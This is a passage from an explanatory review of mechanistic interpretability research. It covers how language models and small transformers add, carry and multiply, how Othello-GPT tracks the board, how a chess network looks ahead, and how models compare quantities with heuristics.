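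This finding doesn't rule out a circular calculation earlier in the network. By layer 43, Gemma is about to output a digit, and nine of the directions Juan and colleagues identified are the ones its output layer uses to select that digit. But the finding does mean we can't assume a method found in Llama is also the main one in newer models.

Gemma reuses parts of its code for numbers. Coordinates that the researchers found for addition or subtraction kept an average of 77% of their effect when applied to the other operation in the same format. When transferred between text and images for the same operation, coordinates kept only 53% of their effect, but this rose to 91% after the researchers rotated and rescaled them. Two tasks can therefore share a structure without using the same directions in the residual stream, and a search for shared neurons or directions might miss that structure.

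Gemma also seems to work out the second digit before it writes the first. For pairs of answers with the same first digit, Juan and colleagues swapped the activations along directions that the output layer does not use. The first digit stayed the same, but the next one changed to the expected digit 78% of the time. Baeumel and colleagues had found no neurons sensitive to the units digit in Gemma 2 9B as it wrote the first digit of a three-digit sum, so the two versions of Gemma may differ here.

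### Two descriptions of the same neurons

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research into evidence for algorithms and evidence for heuristics. It puts Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix in the first category and Zhou and colleagues' long and short waves in the second, even though both groups describe much the same features.

This is possible because the two descriptions overlap. A neuron that is active for even sums follows the rule "the sum is even", so Nikankin and colleagues would list it as a heuristic. Its activity also follows a wave of period 2, high for even numbers and low for odd ones, so Feucht and colleagues would list it as one part of a remainder calculation. For a period of 2, measuring how the neuron responds to different sums could not distinguish the two descriptions.

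For longer periods, the descriptions differ. Compare a neuron that follows the rule "the sum ends in 5" with one that follows a wave of period 10 centred on 5:

| Last digit of the sum | 5 | 4 or 6 | 3 or 7 | 2 or 8 | 1 or 9 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wave | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 |

The program that Nikankin and colleagues used would label both neurons "ends in 5". It uses only the problems to which a neuron contributes most, and for both neurons those all end in 5. Many of the remainder heuristics they reported could therefore be parts of a circular code.

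Some of their range heuristics are harder to explain this way. A wave of period 100 centred on 165 would also peak at 65 and 265. If neuron 12439 in Llama 3 8B followed such a wave, only about a third of the subtractions that activate it most strongly would have answers between 150 and 180, too few to label it a heuristic for that range. The neuron would need to combine several waves, or a wave and a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow for such mixtures in GPT-J, but the mixtures are less orderly than the groups in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, where each neuron has a single period.

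In both accounts, attention heads copy the operands to the final position, a small share of the MLP neurons there does most of the computation, and many partial contributions add up to the answer. Both also place this process in similar layers. Naganna and colleagues found that probes could first recover more than half of Llama 3 8B's answers at layer 19, whether the problem was written in symbols, code or words, and Feucht and colleagues located the addition in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. Reuse across tasks fits both accounts, since Naganna and colleagues also found that tasks shared neurons they had classified as heuristics.

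The two accounts conflict over whether the neurons are organised. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules, while Feucht and colleagues found groups of neurons that each handle one remainder. For addition, the evidence favours some organisation. The neurons' periods suit decimal numbers, as with the last-digit neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and each neuron writes to the circle whose period it follows. For multiplication and division, there is less support for an alternative to the heuristic account, because the helix fits those tasks poorly and Feucht and colleagues tested only addition.

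The neuron counts don't help decide between the two accounts because the neurons were chosen differently. Feucht and colleagues chose 28 neurons in one layer by where those neurons write their output, while Nikankin and colleagues chose 3,200 across 16 layers by their effect on the answer. The models also differ, since Llama 3 8B is an earlier release than Llama 3.1 8B and has different weights. But model differences don't fully explain the disagreement, since Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

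A fairer comparison would fit both rules and waves to the same neurons in one model. Researchers could fit each description to a neuron's activations on half of the sums, then check which better predicts its activations on the other half and how many adjustable values each needs. This would show whether many of the rules are really waves, but not how the neurons add two operands.

To test whether Llama adds by rotation or has a separate stored rule for each pair of digits, researchers could move one operand gradually from 6 to 7 on the circle of period 10 and track the sum's position. If Llama adds by rotation, the sum should move at the same steady rate whatever the other digit is. If it uses stored rules, the sum would probably move in jumps, or at different rates for different pairs.

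## Carrying in long addition and multiplication

In a long sum, changing the last digit of one number can change every digit of the answer. For example, 55,555 + 44,444 is 99,999, but 55,555 + 44,445 is 100,000. In column addition, this isn't a problem because you start at the right. A language model that writes one digit at a time starts at the left, so it has to produce the first digit before it has written any of the others. Carrying is therefore one of the clearest tests of whether a model has a general procedure. A general procedure should work on a long chain of carries as well as on any other sum, while rules that cover the common cases will tend to fail on long chains, which are rare.

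The share of whole answers a model gets right is a poor measure of whether it uses a compact algorithm. A model that treated every column the same way and got each digit right 98% of the time would get about 82% of ten-digit answers right but only 67% of twenty-digit ones. Which digits are wrong, and by how much, is more informative.

### The carry potential

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, adds three ten-digit numbers without writing any working. They describe each step with two quantities. The column sum is the total of the digits in the current column. The carry potential is the total of everything to the right, measured in units of the current column:

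Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1000 + …

Here *r*₁ is the sum of the next column to the right, *r*₂ the sum of the one after that, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the carry.

In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digits add up to 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, the tens to 14 and the units to 11. The potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1 and the first digit of the sum, 651, is 5 + 1 = 6.

The potential also equals the sum of the rest of the numbers (23 + 92 + 36 = 151) divided by 100. A rough estimate of that sum is often enough to find the carry, just as a rough size was enough for two-digit sums in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But no fixed precision is enough for every sum. When the potential is 1.51, any estimate that is at least 1 and below 2 gives the right carry, but when it is 0.999, an estimate that is 0.001 too high gives a carry of 1 instead of 0.

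Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the potential with some random noise, so it gets the carry wrong when the noise pushes the estimate across a whole number. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, and δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, then

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(*z*) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by more than *z* standard deviations. Errors should be common when the potential is close to a whole number and rare when it is halfway between two.

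Qwen3-4B's off-by-one errors followed this pattern fairly well (R² = 0.80), with σ at about 0.05. With this much noise, the model would almost never get the carry wrong at a potential of 1.51, but would about 21% of the time at 1.96. In one example, the correct answer was 1,315,288,899,060, but the model wrote 1,315,289,000,060. At the first wrong digit, the column sum was 18 and the potential was 0.899, so the digit should have been 8. The model wrote 9, as if the potential had reached 1.

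At the position that Wen and colleagues analysed most closely, 93% of the errors were off by one. The noise rose from 0.05 when adding three numbers to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. At 0.25, the model would make mistakes nearly 5% of the time even when the potential was halfway between two whole numbers.

The formula describes where errors occur better than how many there are. If potentials are spread evenly between whole numbers, noise of 0.05 would make about 4% of digits wrong. Roughly two-thirds of the answers would then be entirely right, but Qwen3-4B got only 28% entirely right.

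The researchers also used the two quantities to correct the model. One probe read the last digit of the column sum from the final layer, and another estimated the potential. When no carry within 0.1 of the estimated potential could explain the digit the model was about to write, the researchers replaced that digit with the one the probes implied. This raised digit accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6% and answer accuracy from 28.1% to 32.4%. In a separate test, replacing the estimated carry with the true one raised digit accuracy to 96.0%, while doing the same for the column sum raised it only to 90.5%, so the carry seems to be the weak point.

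These corrections show that the final layer often contains information about the right digit when the model writes a wrong one. They don't show that the model uses a column sum and a carry potential, because a probe trained to predict the correct digit directly did almost as well (89.1%). Wen and colleagues also changed answers from 4 to 5 by pushing the final-layer state towards states with a higher carry. But the model writes 5 in those states, so we would expect this result even if the model didn't represent a carry potential.

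### How far ahead models look

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose a different explanation for errors near whole numbers, which is that models look only one column ahead. When you add two numbers, a column that totals 8 or less never produces a carry, one that totals 10 or more always does, and one that totals 9 does only if it receives a carry. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so a model that ignores the units can't tell whether the answer starts with 3 or 4. Under the proposed rule, the model then guesses at random.

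The researchers tested this on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time. The table shows how often the first digit was right, with 100 sums of each kind:

| Kind of sum | Example | One-column rule | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from units to tens only | 236 + 125 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from tens | 252 + 163 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
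| Tens total 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 50% | 71% | 86% |
| Tens total 9, carry from units | 246 + 155 | 50% | 77% | 81% |

The models made mistakes on the kinds of sum that the rule predicts, but fewer than it predicts. A model that ignored the units would average 50% over the last two rows however it guessed. For example, always carrying would give 0% in one row and 100% in the other. The models averaged 74% and about 84%, so both must use some information from the units.

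The carry-potential model fits these results better. In the last two rows, the potential lies between 0.90 and 1.08, which is close enough to 1 to cause frequent mistakes but usually not close enough to make the answer a pure guess. If we use the noise of 0.05 from Qwen3-4B and assume random units digits, the formula predicts accuracies of about 76% and 68%.

Baeumel and colleagues also calculated that the one-column rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, which is close to the 94.6% to 98.0% they measured on ordinary sums. But they treated all 19 possible column totals as equally likely. With random digits, 10% of columns add up to 9, so the rule should be right only 95% of the time. Three of the four measured results were higher than that.

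Llama-3-8B, which writes a three-digit answer as one token, got at least 99% of the sums right in every row. With six-digit numbers, the answer takes two tokens. The last digit of the first token was wrong much more often when a carry had to pass through a whole column to reach it. Llama therefore seems to handle chains of carries better within a token than across tokens.

In their later study of digit groups, Baeumel and colleagues tried to make a carry move from the tens to the hundreds. They copied the tens neurons' activations from 347 + 482 into 347 + 231. This boosted 528 the most, which has the new tens digit but not the extra hundred that a carry would add to make 628. As with the units, the neurons that determine a column's digit don't seem to pass on its carry. This fits the idea that the model handles column sums and carries separately.

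### Small adders that carry exactly

An exact procedure must handle columns that add up to 9. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* describes how small networks trained only on arithmetic do this. The researchers trained 46 models, most with two or three layers, on numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million problems.

The procedure gives each column one of three labels: 0 if its digits add up to 8 or less, 1 if they add up to 10 or more, and U, for uncertain, if they add up to 9. The units column is labeled 0 instead of U when its digits add up to 9, because nothing carries into it. The carry into any other column is the nearest label to its right that isn't U. For 147 + 255, the tens are U and the units are 1, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. For 55,555 + 44,445, finding the carry into the leftmost column of the answer means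 passing four Us to reach the 1 in the units column. This is a compact algorithm because every column uses the same labels and rule.

Earlier networks performed parts of this procedure. The one-layer model in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) could carry from one column to the next but not through a chain of columns, so it gave 901 for 555 + 446. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) found that the first layer of two-layer models mostly added the digits in each column, attention in the second layer determined which columns needed a carry, and the last MLP added it. Kruthoff also reports suggestive evidence for this arrangement in three 7-billion-parameter language models.

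For the newer models, the evidence is much stronger. An automated search found every part that the procedure requires, in a workable order, in all 27 accurate models that could add. In four models that the researchers studied more closely, a digit flipped when they changed only the carry that decided it, but not in control swaps that left the carry unchanged. In a five-digit model, they kept the 48 of 152 components that the search had identified and set the rest to their averages. This preserved 94% of the model's accuracy, whereas keeping 48 random components preserved none. A harsher test, which replaced the other components' values with those from different problems, preserved 62%.

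The models varied in which attention heads did which job, but the procedure was the same. It is less general than column addition, though, because each model learned to add only numbers of a fixed length. The paper doesn't claim that large language models work this way.

Training data may explain part of the difference. The longest chains of carries appear in about 3 in 10,000 random ten-digit sums, and early versions of the small models failed on them. The researchers then altered 60% of the training examples to include more of these and other hard cases. A model trained on ordinary text probably sees few such chains, so an approximate method would rarely give wrong answers during training.

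Wen and colleagues found a possible link between approximate and exact carrying in small adders of this kind. A partly trained model made most of its errors near whole-number potentials, as Qwen3-4B did, and its internal states formed continuous paths from one digit to the next. In a fully trained model, the states for different digits were more clearly separated. Approximate carrying may therefore be a stage in learning exact carrying, but two models are too few to establish this.

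### Why multiplication is harder to learn

In long multiplication, a column can combine several products. For 12 × 34, the tens column is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the tens digit is 0 and the carry is 1. With two four-digit numbers, the thousands column combines four products, and the carry into it can be as large as 26, compared with at most 1 when adding two numbers.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer network to multiply four-digit numbers. They wrote all numbers with the units first, so the network could work out the carries in the usual order. It still got fewer than 1% of answers right, and a 12-layer network did no better. The two-layer network quickly learned the first two digits and the last, and later the third, but never the four in between.

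The same two-layer design reached 100% accuracy when its training examples initially included the intermediate steps. For 12 × 34, these would be the partial products 48 and 360 and their running total, 408. The researchers removed some of the steps at each stage of training until only the problem and the answer remained, so the network had to do the steps internally.

In the successful network, attention heads in the first layer paired the digits to be multiplied and stored the products at earlier tokens. Heads in the second layer then collected the products for each column. The network also represented digits with waves of periods 2, 5 and 10, like the circular codes in language models. In the network that failed, changing some of the earlier digits had too little effect on the middle digits of the answer.

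Bai and colleagues also found a fix that needed no written working. They trained the network so that a probe could recover the running total for each column, including the carry, from the network's internal state. With this extra training signal, the network learned to multiply perfectly. It therefore had enough capacity for the full procedure, but under standard training it learned only a partial solution.

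*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to writing numbers in a single line. If the products of digits are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step depends only on its neighbours, and a network with 321 parameters can do the multiplication. This shows how compact a multiplication procedure can be, but not that a language model would learn one from input written in a line.

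A much smaller change to the format also helps. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer networks to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. With a space between digits, three networks got 89%, 80% and 78% of answers right. Without spaces, a single network got 1%. They suggest the spaces help because the model predicts each digit at the space before it, where it doesn't also have to represent a digit it has just read.

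At these spaces, the network represented the carry as a position on a ring. To test whether the network used this code, Satariyan and colleagues took a problem with a carry of 10 into the thousands column and copied in the state from a problem with a carry of 5. The two problems had the same column sum in nearly all cases. In 84% of cases, copying the state after the fifth of the six layers produced the digit that a carry of 5 would give. In a test with other pairs of carries, the digit in this column shifted by the expected amount at least 95% of the time, averaged over two networks.

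This is good evidence that the space holds what the network needs to account for the carry, but it might hold the column's total with the carry already added rather than the carry alone. Because the column sums matched, the swap would have the same effect in both cases. The results were less clear for some other middle columns, where a neighbouring space seemed to hold the carry first.

### Multiplication errors in pretrained models

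In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested whether the carry-potential model also explains multiplication errors in language models. They gave five small models 16,991 problems, from one-digit by one-digit up to three-digit by four-digit, and asked for only the answer, with no working. Qwen3.5-0.8B got 60.8% right and Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4%, while Gemma 4 E2B and Llama 3.2 3B each got less than 30%. Longer numbers were much harder. On products of two three-digit numbers, Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% right and Gemma got 2.6%.

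The noise formula predicted Qwen3.5-2B's errors on products of two-digit numbers worse than a constant error rate would have (R² = −1.74). This may be because potentials vary much more in multiplication than in addition. When a model adds three numbers, the potential is always below 3, but for 99 × 99 it reaches 17.

Qwen3.5-2B's errors had a different pattern. When it got the tens digit wrong, its answer still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. A carry that was off by one would have changed the parity, so most of these errors must have had another cause. In the two highest columns, by contrast, 64% and 85% of the errors were off by one.

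A circular code could explain the tens digits. A digit's remainders after division by 2 and by 5 together determine the digit, so a model that got the first remainder right and the second wrong would make errors of this kind. But Bolton and colleagues didn't examine the models' internals. The pattern was also much weaker in the two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma, so it isn't a general feature of how language models multiply.

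### Whether heuristics limit what models can do

Baeumel and colleagues call the one-column lookahead "an inherent weakness" that stops current models from generalising reliably to more complex arithmetic. If models rely on approximate rules, their accuracy should fall as calculations get longer, and within a single pass it does. Noise in the carry grows as Qwen3-4B adds more numbers, and small models released in 2026 still fail on most products of three-digit numbers.

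But the multiplication experiments suggest that this limit depends heavily on training. Bai and colleagues raised a network's accuracy from less than 1% to 100% without making it larger, and Satariyan and colleagues raised theirs from 1% to 89% by adding spaces. Both studies used small networks trained only on multiplication, so they show that transformers can learn to carry in a single pass, but they don't show whether a language model trained on ordinary text would learn to do so.

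Models can largely overcome the limit on what they can calculate in one pass by writing out their working. When Satariyan and colleagues let their network do this, it reached 100% accuracy after 13,000 training steps, compared with at most 89% after 100,000 training steps without written working. Bolton and colleagues contrast the arithmetic failures of small models with the research mathematics that AI now does, including OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations. AI can therefore solve problems over many passes that a model can't solve in one.

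## Tracking the board in a network trained on Othello

In the board game Othello, the effect of a move depends on every move before it, but a short program can follow a game by replaying the moves in order. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves to see whether it would keep track of the board or only learn which moves tend to follow which. Researchers have since studied whether this network, called Othello-GPT, tracks the board with a compact procedure or a collection of local rules.

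In Othello, a player must place a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken line of the opponent's discs lies between it and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. The line can run along a row, column or diagonal, and one move can trap discs along several lines.

Othello-GPT has eight layers and 25 million parameters. Each token stands for one of the 60 squares where players can place a disc, since the four in the centre are filled at the start. Li and colleagues trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves without showing it the board or the rules. The network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version trained without games opening with C5, one of the four possible first moves, had an error rate of 0.02%.

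### Reading and changing the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to tell from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Probes with a hidden layer got up to 98.3% of squares right, but linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the pattern was simple but, as with modular multiplication, had been described in the wrong terms. When they replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, linear probes were more than 99% accurate.

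A probe can get many squares right from information about who placed each disc alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore uses a stricter baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. Only accuracy above this baseline is evidence that the network tracks captures. The evidence for board tracking was strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

To test whether the network uses this board, Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disc by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream at every layer. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed as errors. The network averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations unchanged. This is strong evidence that the board affects which moves the network predicts.

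The network may not rely only on its representation of the board to predict legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it uses simpler shortcuts late in the game, when an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. Editing the board representation still changed the predicted moves at this stage, so the network probably combines the shortcuts with the board.

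### A local rule that sometimes misfires

In July 2024, four researchers published an interim report on how Othello-GPT computes the state of the board and derives legal moves from it. They found a fairly orderly mechanism for tracking empty squares. A filled square never becomes empty again, so the network only has to check whether a square's token appears in the list of moves. The latest move's token and a neuron for that square mark the square as filled. One attention head does the same for the previous move, and another does it for the move before that. The researchers suspected that other heads handle older moves, but didn't check.

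Working out who owns each disc is harder. The report describes a neuron in layer 1 (the layers are numbered 0 to 7) that follows this rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are filled, then B4, C4 and D4 are "yours". These four squares form a straight line from the edge of the board. A player who has just moved to A4 has probably captured discs along that line, and those discs are "yours" from the next player's point of view.

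The researchers also traced how the network detects whether anyone has played B4. A neuron in layer 0 suppresses the rule neuron until someone plays there. Attention heads then switch off the layer 0 neuron, so the rule neuron can activate.

However, the rule checks only that B4 and C4 are filled, not who owns them. If the move to A4 captured discs along a diagonal instead, B4 and C4 may still belong to the next player, and the neuron then pushes the network towards the wrong answer. Later layers correct the mistake, but the network takes longer to settle on the right owner. The probes' readings for many squares rose and fell repeatedly over the first five layers, as we would expect if many fallible rules were partly cancelling one another out.

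The neuron's rule also applies only to this one line. A program would use the same check for every line on the board, but Othello-GPT seems to need a separate rule for the same pattern elsewhere.

### Neurons that detect legal moves

Once the network has worked out the state of the board, it still has to find the legal moves. One pattern that makes a move legal is an empty square next to one opposing disc, with one of the player's own discs just beyond it. There are 1,036 such patterns, 15 to 18 for each playable square.

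The researchers treated each neuron as a detector that is on when its activation exceeds a threshold. They scored the detectors with F1, which combines precision (the share of the neuron's "on" positions that contain a pattern it detects) and recall (the share of positions with such a pattern in which the neuron is on):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1. If a neuron were on in 100 positions, correctly in 99 of them, and off in one position where it should have been on, its precision, recall and F1 would all be 0.99.

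Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99 for a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns. Coverage rose to 90.6% with a threshold of 0.9 and fewer restrictions on which neurons counted. These labels fit their neurons much more closely than the labels for Llama 3 8B. But a neuron can score highly for a group of patterns and still miss the rarest one, so the coverage figures may be somewhat too high.

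Switching off a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of only 1.5 percentage points. With ten equally likely legal moves, that would lower one move's probability from 10% to 8.5%, so several neurons probably support each move. In the last layer, switching off a pattern neuron raised the probability of its move by an average of 15 points, so these neurons normally lower it. The researchers suggest that this evens out the probabilities, since every legal move is equally likely in random games.

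Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made. The move count helps the network guess which moves are legal, because corners can't be legal in the first few moves and become more likely later. A program that computed the board state wouldn't need it. The researchers hadn't worked out how the network uses these neurons.

They also suggested the remaining 0.01% of errors might come from rare positions the rules handle badly, though they hadn't examined the errors. Their best guess was that the network uses "just a bag of independent heuristics", but they said they "cannot rule out that it also learns a single succinct algorithm".

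### Why the network can't replay the game

In the discussion after the report, one reader questioned whether a transformer of this size could do much better. To replay a game, the network would need the finished board after move 19 to work out the board after move 20. At each position, a layer can read only what earlier layers produced at previous positions. If the network finishes each board in layer 5, it can't use the board after move 19 at move 20 until layer 6, when the board after move 20 should already be complete.

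Nanda and colleagues had similarly noted that replaying a full game one move at a time would take about 60 layers. Othello-GPT has eight, so it must work from partial results at earlier positions. One way to do this is to apply rules that are probably right and correct their errors in later layers. The reader also doubted that a general rule would save much, because the network would still have to apply it separately all over the board in the same forward pass. Another reply used circuit theory to question whether a set of parallel rules is an alternative to an algorithm.

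Some evidence suggests that the network does depend on partial results from earlier positions. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compared an ordinary Othello network with a "myopic" one, whose training does not reward computation at one position for helping with later predictions. The myopic network performed worse, and its activations contained much less information about the board.

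The depth limit rules out a move-by-move replay, but it doesn't show that local rules are the best alternative. Small networks that add long numbers face a similar limit and still compute carries exactly, because they can determine each carry by finding the nearest column that doesn't add up to 9. It isn't clear whether Othello has a comparable shortcut, since one capture can change which discs a later move captures in several directions.

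### How far the rules explain the network

Two of the four researchers joined a larger follow-up study, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025). For each neuron, the team fitted a small decision tree to predict its activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, such as "Is C4 empty?" In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced well-explained neurons with their trees' predictions, but did much worse when they removed those neurons instead.

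They then chose two patterns that could make the same move legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons for one pattern and tested the network on positions that contained only that pattern, and on positions that contained only the other:

| Effect on the move | Matching pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability, all 60 squares | 5.7 points | 3.1 points |
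| Probability falls below 1% of its original value, all 60 squares | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% |
| Same measure, 48 outer squares | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The neurons are therefore fairly specific to their patterns. But even in the best case, the move kept more than 1% of its original probability over 90% of the time. Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms. They also cite a 2025 study by Jim Maar, which found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones. They don't consider these circuits rule-based. Researchers thus still only partly understand how the network computes captures.

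The rules share a representation of the board. When Singh and colleagues removed the directions their probes used to read each square and trained new probes, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three options. Apparently, there was no second copy of the board that a linear probe could read. This counts against the strongest version of the "independent heuristics" account, since many rules must contribute to the same representation and many others must use it.

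Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for more structure in the network's representation of the board. Ordinary probes use 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. They instead trained a probe that combines one code for the square with another for its state. This probe was still 99% accurate with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary probes, and its square codes partly reflected the board's rows and columns.

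Much of that saving comes from the fact that a probe choosing between three states needs only two directions per square, which already reduces the total to 65,536 parameters. The more interesting saving is that 52 dimensions were enough for the 64 squares, so there is some shared structure, but not much compression. The result concerns how the network stores the board rather than how it works out captures.

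The shared board is nevertheless quite general. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on pairs of games with different rules, such as ordinary Othello and a version in which captured discs disappear. Editing the board in one game with probes trained on the other worked almost as well as using probes trained on the same game, so the networks had apparently not learned a separate board for each set of rules.

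How well the network tracks the board also depends on its training and the stage of the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during a game, reaching 7.1% by move 58. They also cite earlier work in which a version trained on championship games produced mostly invalid games after researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, so good predictions on familiar games don't guarantee reliable tracking.

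### Look-ahead in a chess network

A network trained on chess shows signs of a more recognisable procedure. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. The engine normally searches through possible moves, but the paper examines a single forward pass without this search. It uses about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version couldn't, to test whether the network computes ahead to the "third move", its own next move after the opponent's reply.

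Leela's network has a separate residual stream for each square of the board. Patching the square where the third move would land, using activations from a slightly altered position, sharply reduced the odds of the correct first move. In layer 10, the average effect was equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Patching most other squares had far less effect. One attention head often passed information from the third move's square to the first move's square, and blocking that single connection did more damage than blocking all the head's other connections. A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

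This is good evidence that the network uses information about future moves, but Jenner and colleagues don't explain how it finds those moves. Heuristics could help it do so. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, and evidence that the network considers alternative lines of play. But the mechanism varied with the type of position. The attention head that mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved mattered less in other positions.

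The contrast with Othello-GPT may come as much from the tasks as from the networks. Leela receives the current board as input, whereas Othello-GPT has to reconstruct it from a list of moves. Leela also has 15 layers to look a few moves ahead, while Othello-GPT has eight to account for up to 60 moves. The methods differ too, since Jenner and colleagues tested for one particular procedure and the Othello researchers catalogued what individual neurons do.

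Leela's look-ahead also doesn't always determine its choice. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) found 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move was the network's top choice at a middle layer but not at the end. The signs of look-ahead were still present, but the later layers favoured safer moves, often over a winning sacrifice. Steering the network away from this preference led it to solve 71.7% of these puzzles. A network can therefore contain a working look-ahead mechanism and still choose a different move because of a learned preference.

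## Comparing quantities, navigating streets and predicting orbits

Most of the evidence so far comes from examining networks' internals. Researchers have also inferred heuristics from outputs alone, by checking whether a network's answers fit a general rule, such as "convert both lengths to metres, then compare them". If the network makes systematic errors on unusual pairs, that rule probably doesn't produce its answers for those pairs. The errors alone don't show whether the network uses a set of heuristics, a different general rule, or the right rule carried out unreliably.

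### Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

In June 2026, *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* tested seven open models on questions like this one, using lengths and masses in metric and imperial units. Three simple rules give these answers:

| Rule | 110 cm or 1.2 m? | 130 cm or 1.2 m? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the larger number | 110 cm | 130 cm |
| Choose the larger unit | 1.2 m | 1.2 m |
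| Convert, then compare | 1.2 m | 130 cm |

The first two rules are heuristics, since each is sometimes wrong. Combining them doesn't help here, because in both questions the first quantity has the larger number and the second has the larger unit. A model that used only these two facts would give the same answer to both questions and get one wrong.

The researchers measured how close each comparison was with

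margin = log *r*₁ − log *r*₂ + log *s*₁ − log *s*₂

where *r* is the number and *s* is the size of the unit. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04, and the minus sign means that the second length is greater. In one test, accuracy was 100% when one quantity was 10 to 100 times the other, but only 75% to 79% when they differed by less than a factor of about 1.6.

This drop alone isn't evidence for heuristics, because a model that converted both quantities with small errors would also struggle with near-ties, just as Qwen3-4B's noisy carry estimates lead to errors near whole numbers. But noisy conversion should produce errors in both directions, whereas a heuristic would keep favouring the same kind of answer, such as the one with the larger unit.

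To tell these apart, the researchers fitted simple linear formulas, called surrogate models, to the strength of a model's preference for one answer over the other. Each formula used a different set of clues. They fitted the formulas on 20,000 questions and tested them on 5,000 others. This table shows how much of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences each formula explained (R²) for metric lengths:

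| Clues | All questions | Near-ties |
|---|---|---|
| Exact margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities in a common unit | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Ratio of the numbers and ratio of the units | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| All heuristic clues | 0.886 | 0.687 |

The fourth row is the best evidence for heuristics. When two quantities in different metric units are nearly equal, the one with the smaller unit always has the larger number, so the two clues conflict. A formula that uses only these clues still predicts most of the variation in the model's preferences, while the exact margin predicts almost none.

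The advantage across all questions is less secure. A linear formula assumes that the model's preference keeps growing with the margin, but the preference may level off once the answer is obvious. When the researchers allowed for this, the exact margin predicted preferences across all questions better than any other set of clues. It still predicted preferences poorly on near-ties, so the case for heuristics depends mainly on those questions.

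The researchers then used distributed alignment search to look for the same quantities inside the models. They took the comparison of numbers from one question and the comparison of units from another, and inserted both into a third. If the first question has 110 and 1.2, and the second has millimetres and metres, the model should answer as if comparing 110 mm with 1.2 m, and choose the second quantity. Averaged over three layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, these swaps produced the predicted answer 89.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. Swapping the two converted quantities instead worked 80.8% of the time, and swapping all four numbers and units separately worked 77.7%.

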